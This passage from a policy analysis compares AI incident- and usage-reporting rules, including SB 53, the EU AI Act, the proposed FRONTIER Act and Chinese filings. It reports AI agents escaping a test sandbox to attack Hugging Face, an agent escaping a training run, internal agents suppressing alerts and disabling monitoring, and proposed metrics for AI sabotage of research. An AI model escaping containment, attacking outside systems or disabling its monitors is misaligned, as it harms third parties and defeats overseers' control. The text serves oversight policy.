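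The duty was also weaker because the agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

### What the revoked federal order would have shown

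OpenAI's quarterly notification would have been due on 15 July if Executive Order 14110 had survived, the Commerce Department had finalised its rule as proposed, and OpenAI's models had exceeded 10^26 operations. That was two days after the attack ended and before OpenAI had publicly linked the attack to its models. The notification would have listed planned training runs and computing clusters but would not have mentioned the escape.

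Even if Commerce had sent its questions the same day, OpenAI's answers would not have been due until 14 August, more than three weeks after its public post. The answers would have had to include results from red-team tests of hacking, so Commerce would probably have received the scores from this test or from earlier ones like it.

The federal government might even have learned of the escape, because a company could hardly describe a hacking test honestly without mentioning that the models had left the test environment to look for the answers. The event happened during an evaluation, which gives OpenAI an argument against reporting it in California but would have brought it closer to the federal duty to report test results. Even so, the order set no deadline for reporting incidents, and none of its listed topics required OpenAI to say whether the sandbox was properly sealed.

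### The 27 public incidents and the more than 80 reported to investigators

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that this conduct violated its Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance.

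According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued but had told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure counts the times OpenAI said it had lost control of autonomous agents during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", and his office has called them cyber incidents, but the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Some of the events in the complaint involved agents getting internet access during tests or misusing shared software services.

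If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the cases it knew of. But the figures may well not be comparable. The press accounts don't give a shared definition or period for the two counts, and OpenAI might have described several related escapes as one incident in a public post and listed them separately for investigators. SB 53 also didn't necessarily require OpenAI to report the other 50 or more, since most of them probably injured nobody.

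OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had "undertaken an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI had also published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations. No court has tested the allegations.

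The investigation produced a larger number than public disclosure did, which suggests that the power to ask questions was more useful here than the reporting duty. According to the Los Angeles Times, however, Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

Press accounts of the lawsuit don't mention a claim that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline. This is only weak evidence that the state didn't consider the attack reportable, because prosecutors may have preferred claims with fewer disputed definitions. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, and the state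 also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. One was reportedly a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. IBTimes UK supports only the June access, so the Medicare link and the two later dates are less certain.

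If the dates are right, the Australian government did not learn that someone else's AI had reached its data until 10 to 15 weeks later. Most of that delay probably came before OpenAI knew. The EU and California deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they would not have shortened this part of the delay. A law would have to require monitoring that detects such events sooner.

The rest of the delay, from discovery to notice, was between 10 and 40 days. That is longer than the EU code's five-day deadline, and longer than California's 15-day deadline unless OpenAI made the discovery on or after 26 August. But both deadlines are for telling a regulator, so a company could report to California within 15 days and still leave the affected government to find out from someone else.

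### Missing facts about use and capability

OpenAI knew its models might be good at hacking, because it was testing how good they were. The missing facts were how strong the unreleased model was and whether a model that scored well on the test could also attack a real company. Regular reports of test results would have given a regulator at least a partial answer.

The other missing facts concerned how OpenAI was using the models. It had switched off their cyberattack filters and left a software service connected to the outside world. According to The Next Web, it had never confirmed that the environment was isolated. Agents that should have worked separately were exchanging messages, and monitoring had already failed to catch one escape. These facts mattered at least as much as the scores, because the models could not have reached Hugging Face from a disconnected network.

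In comments quoted by Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related criticism of the word "rogue". She argued that it leads people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task the AI was directed to do, and that few people understand the limits of sandboxes or the tools companies give their models. If she is right, it is more important to report the tools and the test environment, because OpenAI chose both.

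OpenAI couldn't have reported what it didn't know, and it seems not to have known that the sandbox had a way out or that agents had escaped a second time. But it knew that the filters were off, and after the first escape it knew that agents could reach the internet. A duty to describe the test environment might have made someone check whether it was sealed. A report alone might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own staff knew of the first escape and the agents still got out again. A regulator would also have had to ask what OpenAI had changed and insist on an answer.

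Later events also largely involved monitoring. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That fits California's deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does, because OpenAI was using those agents rather than evaluating them. OpenAI would again have decided whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

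### Checking the eight facts

The table shows how the duties in force in July 2026, under SB 53 and the EU AI Act with its code of practice, applied to the Hugging Face attack.

| Fact about use | Did a duty cover it? | What was required, or how the fact came out |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | No | OpenAI's post of 21 July revealed that the models were in an internal test |
| Volume of use | No | METR counted about 1,200 agents |
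| Tools and permissions | No | OpenAI described the link to outside software after the attack |
| Autonomy | No | Hugging Face and METR reconstructed days of activity by hundreds of agents |
| Safeguards in force | Partly | The EU code covers versions in use, which may include the test version of GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not the unreleased model |
| Internal use | Partly | California was owed summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but no description of the test |
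| Changes after release | Not tested | OpenAI had not released the main model |
| Incidents and near misses | Disputed | The attack was arguably reportable in California and the EU, but the earlier escapes came out at a conference |

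## The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills of 2026

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI reporting, but its members had proposed several. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It would require developers to report more kinds of incident than California does, and to report them faster. It would also stop states from imposing most reporting duties of their own.

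The bill would give the Commerce Department clear authority from Congress to collect these reports. The department lacked such authority in 2024, when Obernolte objected to its use of the Defense Production Act.

### Who would have to report

The bill covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Like California's SB 53, it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. The duties increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

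According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, the spending test would catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous costs. It would catch some that California's $500 million revenue test misses. But a company has to meet both of the bill's tests, so a laboratory with no product could spend $5 billion and stay in the lowest tier.

Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the detailed rules. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the workload manageable if the number of models above 10^26 grows as fast as Kumar and Manning forecast. But if smaller models became dangerous through longer reasoning or better tools, only Congress could extend the law to them.

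### What they would report

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who receives it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Large developers | Yearly, and after material changes | The Under Secretary, who publishes a list | Ownership and contacts |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly | The public | Capability, and decisions about use |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | Yearly | The public and the Under Secretary, with redactions | Whether the company follows its framework |
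| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By release | The public | Capability and intended use |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large developers | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | The Under Secretary, confidentially | Use |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The Under Secretary, confidentially | Mostly use |
| Independent assessment | Very large developers | At least every six months | The Under Secretary, with a redacted public version | Capability and use |

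As in California, none of these duties requires a developer to state its training compute.

The transparency report has much the same contents as California's, but the federal rule on updating it is stronger. A developer would have to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include adding a feature and releasing the weights. The Under Secretary would write the criteria, whereas California lets large developers set their own. A developer might therefore have to publish a new report if it gave its model a web browser, but probably not if its users grew from 10 million to 100 million, because it would still be deploying the same product in the same way.

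The federal bill also improves on the summary of internal-use risks required by California's SB 53. SB 53 leaves it unclear what a company must provide if it has made no assessment, but the federal bill requires a summary of "an assessment", so a company would presumably have to make one. The company would also need the Under Secretary's agreement to replace the three-month cycle. But, like California's, the federal summary could omit the number of agents the company runs and the systems they can enter.

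Outsiders would have some right to look for those facts. Each large developer's yearly auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it needs, but only to check whether the company follows its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This organisation would have similar access, and its work would cover internal use as well as release. The Under Secretary could then request its supporting materials, including any token counts or lists of agents' permissions it had collected, but the bill doesn't require it to collect either.

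This omission is stranger given the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular users, purposes, access channels or safeguards. To write an order that narrow, officials would need to know who uses the model and how, but no routine report would include this information.

### Incidents that injure nobody

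The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control of the model. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it had occurred. This starting point would also settle much of the doubt about when California's 15 days begin.

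When she co-sponsored the bill, Representative Erin Houchin called OpenAI's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face would have been due no later than 24 July, assuming the models exceeded 10^26 operations. That is three days after the company's public post, so the government would have gained little from the report.

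The earlier escape matters more. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet before the attack. If that counted as a loss of control under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report it to Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce could have asked what the company had changed. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could argue that agents in a poorly isolated test environment were still under its control because staff could switch them off.

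The incident form would cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved. The Under Secretary could add items by regulation, without Congress amending the law. A rule requiring developers to list the model's tools, permissions and disabled safeguards would make each report much more useful.

### Confidentiality and penalties

Incident reports and internal-use summaries would be confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know could read them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both. The summaries would therefore reach more people who can act on them than in California, which keeps its summaries within one emergency agency.

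The bill exempts the independent assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. To withhold those, Commerce would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. A developer could redact its public documents but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The text is inconsistent about the yearly audit, because one clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy and another seems to require an unredacted one.

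Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every day would count as a new violation. A developer that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. Unlike California's penalty, the federal one would also apply to developers below the large tier. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

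The bill gives employees no channel for reporting violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*. A company that concealed an incident might therefore face little risk of discovery, especially if it was too small to need a yearly audit.

### Reporting dangerous capabilities

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, four weeks before H.R. 9925. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), which gives no bill number, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. Commerce would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs.

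Moran's bill would let Commerce decide which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts, so it could include a small biological model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The duty to report dangerous capabilities is also new. If a developer discovered on 20 April that a model it had already released could write working exploits, Moran's bill would require it to tell Commerce by 27 April. Under H.R. 9925, the discovery would not in itself be a critical safety incident. A very large developer's licensed assessor would have to report within seven days of deciding that the discovery invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safeguards, but a smaller developer would have no such assessor.

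Moran's bill would therefore collect more information about capability, while H.R. 9925 would collect more about use through its internal-use summaries and assessments. The two bills would complement each other fairly well.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan plan, the SAFE AI Act, in November. The outline has no bill number and imposes no duties. It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models.

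*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Warner's plan and several others. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of lost control over agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Of the events these plans would make reportable, failed safeguards come closest to near misses. Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support only voluntary reports. H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would leave a federal commission to set transparency requirements within a year of enactment.

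### What states could no longer require

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would preempt (override) state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws targeted. The bill doesn't define "new", so a state could argue that it may keep enforcing a law already in force, but the sponsors clearly intend otherwise.

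The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption in H.R. 9925 is narrower, since those summaries mostly don't concern catastrophic risk, but it has no end date.

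Section 9 would bar states from requiring some reports that the federal duties would not replace. The bar covers reports of incidents involving any AI model, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation", whereas the federal duty covers only critical safety incidents at developers above 10^26 operations. A state could not require the maker of a small biological model to report that its safeguards had failed, and federal law would not require it either. Section 9 would also bar states from requiring disclosures about a model's deployment, such as user numbers or tool permissions, when they relate to catastrophic risk.

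Preemption could also begin before the federal duties do, because Section 9 has no start date of its own and would presumably apply on enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. Until then, some information that California now receives might go to nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could remain.

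States would still have some ways to learn how AI is used. They could regulate businesses that deploy other companies' models, for example by requiring a bank to report how many AI agents it runs and what those agents can access. They could also enforce laws that apply to everyone. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on such laws, and the investigation behind it produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control.

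On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. If a state required reports of failed safeguards within 15 days, for example, its law would cover more events than the federal bill but allow more time to report them, and a court might have to compare the two laws clause by clause.

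### One rulebook or several

The industry's main argument is about cost. CCIA, the technology trade association, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate dates from November 2025 and covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence about the cost of requiring reports from a few frontier developers.

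A better argument for one rulebook is that it would make the information easier to use. One office would receive every report, with one definition of an incident and one deadline, and could notice that three companies had reported the same kind of escape. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, warned on a panel on 1 December that states could adopt different definitions of AI products (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If states defined incidents differently, their counts would also be hard to compare.

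Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. His own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No federal bill described here has a similar trigger based on use. HB 286 died in Utah's Senate after the White House opposed it. H.R. 9925 would still allow rules protecting minors, but it would block HB 286's safety plans and incident reports.

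In a more recent example, California agencies recommended on 16 November that developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development. Section 9(b) as introduced would probably stop the state from requiring this disclosure. Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. The federal plan may have developed independently, but it suggests that states and Congress can identify the same gap in what developers disclose.

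The states' record only weakly supports their argument. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while those that became law mostly mirrored what companies already did. H.R. 9925 would give the public and officials more information than SB 53 does in almost every category. Still, on information alone, the case against the July version of section 9(b) seems stronger than the case for it, because the section would prevent states from requiring information that federal law does not. A federal minimum that states could exceed, combined with a single federal reporting form, would keep most of the benefit of comparable data.

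### Where matters stood in December 2026

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Like every other pending bill, it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under a new number. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes, according to the same Politico reporting. President Trump, who has resisted limits on the industry, could veto any bill they pass.

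AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core of a bill and no agreement on preemption. Mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals.

The federal government relies partly on a voluntary accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP, the accord's measures include safety assessments by internal and external auditors. An auditor with good access could learn more about a model's use than anyone could from a report under H.R. 9925. But the accord does not make it illegal for a company to skip the audit or withhold an awkward finding.

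### Checking the eight facts

The table covers H.R. 9925 as introduced, and leaves out anything an official or assessor would have to request.

| Fact about use | Covered? | What a developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Partly | General restrictions and any release of weights, but not who the customers are |
| Volume of use | No | Intended uses, but no count of users, requests or tokens |
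| Tools and permissions | Partly | New features that call for a new risk assessment, but not what customers have connected |
| Autonomy | No | Losses of control, but not how long models run unsupervised or how many copies work at once |
| Safeguards in force | Partly | A large developer's general approach and steps taken for each model, but not which users are exempt |
| Internal use | Partly | Summaries of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments, but not the scale or nature of the use |
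| Changes after release | Partly | A new report for a substantial modification, under federal criteria |
| Incidents and near misses | Mostly | Loss of control and access to weights even without injury, but not lesser failures of safeguards |

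## Chinese service filings and proposals to report internal use

Nearly every law and bill described so far uses compute to decide who must report, but China's rules depend on whether a company offers a service to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several Chinese central government ministries issued in July 2023, apply to companies that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They set no compute threshold, so they apply regardless of the model's size.

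### What a Chinese filing contains

Article 17 of the measures covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most general-purpose chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing follows China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which list the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report, and the information the provider proposes to publish. The provider must file within ten working days of launch and update the filing within ten working days of any change to these details. In practice, companies have generally had to pass the security assessment before launching a chatbot.

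Two other articles give the authorities information about use. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content in its output, or someone using the service to break the law, must deal with it and tell the authorities. This is much broader than California's duty to report critical safety incidents, because it applies even when nobody is hurt. But the measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, so the same duty helps the government police political speech. A country that wanted only the reports of dangerous misuse would have to separate them from reports of political speech. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and ask about the source, size and labelling of its training data.

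Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train the 400-billion-parameter example model and run thousands of copies of it to write code for its successor without having to file under the measures. A company would have to file if it offered the public a chatbot with 5 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, although training that model takes only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,200 times less than the larger model. Other Chinese laws on data and network security would still apply to the larger model, but they don't replace the filing.

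The American order had the opposite gap, because it required a company to report its training plans but not its customers. Public use triggers the Chinese filing, but the listed items don't include the number of users, an inventory of tools or how long the service operates unsupervised. Officials learn that a service exists, what it is for and how its provider has judged its safety. California's compute trigger similarly leads to reports that never state the compute.

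### Why regulators can't see internal use

The exemption matters because companies may give the models they use internally access that they would never give a customer's model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers' internal use often involves "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

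Outsiders can learn about a public product without a reporting law, because users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. They learn almost nothing about a model used only inside the company until something goes wrong. Kwon and Casper argue that this creates a circular problem. To show that a law covers an internal model, a regulator needs to know the model's training compute, its capabilities and how the company uses it, but the regulator often has no power to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

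Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, which is more than any law described earlier gives a regulator, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill also enforces its duties by barring developers that don't comply from deploying their models, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A developer that never released its model could therefore break the law for years without triggering the ban. New York's registration rule partly solves the problem of knowing whom to ask, since developers must identify themselves, but they don't have to list the models they run internally.

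Internal models also change gradually. A company can fine-tune one every day and connect it to another system each week without anything that resembles a release. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily through February, each change too small to count as material under the company's own criteria. If 60 such changes each raised the model's success rate on some task by 1 per cent of its previous value, the rate would end up about 82 per cent higher without any single change requiring a report.

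Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without endorsing one. A law could apply when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow the risk closely, but a regulator would mostly have to take the company's word on whether a model met them. A law could instead limit cumulative inference compute. The example model would reach a hypothetical limit of 10^25 FLOP after 12.5 trillion tokens of internal use. A compute limit is harder to dispute, but it treats routine software tests the same as unsupervised research that uses the same number of tokens.

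### Fifteen questions about internal models

Both remedies set when a reporting duty begins, but a legislature would still have to decide what the report contains. Charnock and colleagues criticised the EU code's Measure 7.1 for not specifying the contents, and they propose 15 questions in four categories. Developers could use the answers in public documents and in confidential ones such as California's internal-use summaries.

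Charnock and colleagues' proposal depends on an unusual definition of internal deployment. Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it, whereas Charnock and colleagues include any model that carries out "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if customers can also buy it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues' definition seems better for a reporting law, because a model that can alter its successor's training code poses much the same risk if the public can also use it. But although the definition covers models that evaluate other models, it does not clearly cover models that are being evaluated. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, so OpenAI could have argued that the proposal did not cover them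 unless staff also used them for other work.

The capability questions cover how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on a few tests of software engineering and AI research, and whether they are far ahead in a field such as cyberattack. Another question is about the share of the company's internal inference that runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the previous month. A regulator could use the answers to notice that a company had moved its own work to a much stronger unreleased model.

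That number needs a tighter definition. The proposal lets developers measure the share in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. If staff send equal numbers of tokens to the 400-billion-parameter model and to a public model with 40 billion parameters, the larger model's share is 50 per cent in tokens and about 91 per cent in FLOP. Charnock and colleagues also describe the question as a comparison of internal models with public ones, although by their definition a model can be both. A share also does not show scale, because 70 per cent of 10^23 FLOP a day and 70 per cent of 10^25 look identical. The California agencies' proposal to disclose the computing power used to automate AI development would supply the missing total.

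Under usage, developers would list the tasks they give internal models and say whether the models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. This is the most direct question about autonomy in any of the AI cases. Developers would also report what proportion of changes to their training pipeline (the code and data that produce new models) human experts review, and how.

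The percentage of changes that experts review is useful to know, but it can stay the same while the number of unreviewed changes grows. If a company makes 2,000 changes a month and experts review 90 per cent of them, 200 go unreviewed. If AI then increases the number of changes to 20,000, 2,000 go unreviewed even if experts still review 90 per cent. The company should therefore also report the total number of changes, which would take almost no extra effort.

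The safety questions cover monitoring, logging, human approval and scores on tests for misaligned behaviour. Developers would also have to explain how they had stress-tested their safeguards, for instance by trying to train a model to fool its monitors. The governance questions cover prohibited uses, rules for staff, planned responses to worrying behaviour, how often the company reviews its practices, and roughly how many employees can use the models and how senior they are. Charnock and colleagues also recommend disclosing recent incidents, but their questions cover only the channels for reporting them.

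A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. To limit the work, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one when little had changed. Reports would have to include new uses on privileged tasks, even if the developer thought its earlier risk assessment covered them. This addresses a weakness in the EU code, under which the developer decides whether a change undermines its own reasoning.

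Because companies may resist answering all 15 of the proposal's questions, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four: the behaviours the company monitors and its planned responses, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards in place, and the share of pipeline changes that experts review. They chose these partly because they impose little burden, but that also limits what a regulator would learn. Only the review share is a number about use. The four answers wouldn't show how long models run unsupervised, which seems at least as important as a general account of the safeguards.

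### Measuring the gap in oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking internal use. They are meant to show whether automation is widening or narrowing the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, but it can also narrow it, because AI systems leave extensive logs and can help with the checking.

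They consider four suitable for confidential reporting to governments:

1. How much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as which research to pursue or when to deploy a model.
2. The number and severity of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour.
3. How the company divides its compute among research activities.
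4. Compute spending as a share of all AI research spending, which may rise as machines replace staff.

The incident count would fill a large gap in California's law, which requires a report of deception only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the count is ambiguous because it also rises when monitoring improves. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose staged tests in which a company instructs a model to sabotage work and measures how often its monitors notice. If a company catches 20 real incidents when its tested detection rate is 50 per cent, and 30 a year later when the rate is 90 per cent, the count has risen by half but the estimated number of incidents has fallen from 40 to about 33. This estimate assumes that monitors catch real sabotage as often as staged sabotage, which may well be false, but it is better than the count alone.

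Another of their metrics is a list of the actions that AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, including none. This would cover tools and permissions better than any current law does. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking it, but leave it out of the four metrics they suggest for governments. If a government could add one metric to those four, it should probably add this one, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a connection that someone might have noticed from such a list.

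All of these reports describe models already in use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that companies share information earlier. Before internal deployment begins, they would prepare a "system card" covering the model's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures, and give it to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Companies would also set tiers of access for their own employees and create two internal bodies to oversee deployment. In return for openness, governments might offer access to energy or help with security.

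Like California's release-day report, a card written before deployment can describe only planned use. But the card would reach a government before the model had months to work on its successor. The proposals of Stix and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues therefore complement each other, with a card before deployment and a report on actual use each quarter.

### What companies disclose without a duty

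A law would add little if companies already published most of this. The broadest evidence on what they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover what happens downstream. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI.

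The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. They were much more willing to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Mandatory reporting has so far concentrated on test results, which companies already disclose the most voluntarily, and has mostly left out how models are used, one of the areas they disclose least.

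The indicators on use include basic measures such as the amount of use, its division between consumers and businesses, its geographic spread and the number of monthly users of a company's main products. The Index also covers how a company divides its compute internally. Companies withhold their training compute from the public, even though that number determines whether many laws apply to them. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

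The average score fell 17 points from 2024, but this overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's project summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent, which is better evidence of declining cooperation. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored much higher, so a low score can partly reflect a lack of effort. Requiring every company to complete the same form would remove that difference.

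China's filing duty doesn't seem to have made its companies open with the public. DeepSeek scored 32 on the Index and Alibaba scored 26. Stanford CRFM found that American companies scored higher on average than the four from other countries, mostly because of downstream topics such as usage data. The Index counts only public information, so Chinese regulators may know more than the public does. Four companies are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

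Since that edition, developers have become more open about internal use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, the role of AI in its development work, its ability to oversee AI agents and the resources those agents use. OpenAI has published similar figures, including how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, broken down by estimated task length. These reports disclose more than California requires.

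Neither company has proposed a level at which these metrics would lead it to limit its use of AI. Each also chooses what to measure, so it can drop a figure that becomes embarrassing. Still, the reports are good evidence that such reporting is feasible. Once one company has published figures on human intervention in its agents' work, its competitors will find it hard to argue that they can't measure the same thing.

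### Trade secrets, attackers and racing

The first argument for narrow reporting is that it protects trade secrets. A detailed account of where AI fits into a training pipeline could show a competitor how to copy the pipeline, and a shift in compute could reveal a new model months before release. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applies that exception to information about training. For example, a company could tell the public whether it considers its data-centre security sufficient and tell the government exactly what level of security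 it has reached.

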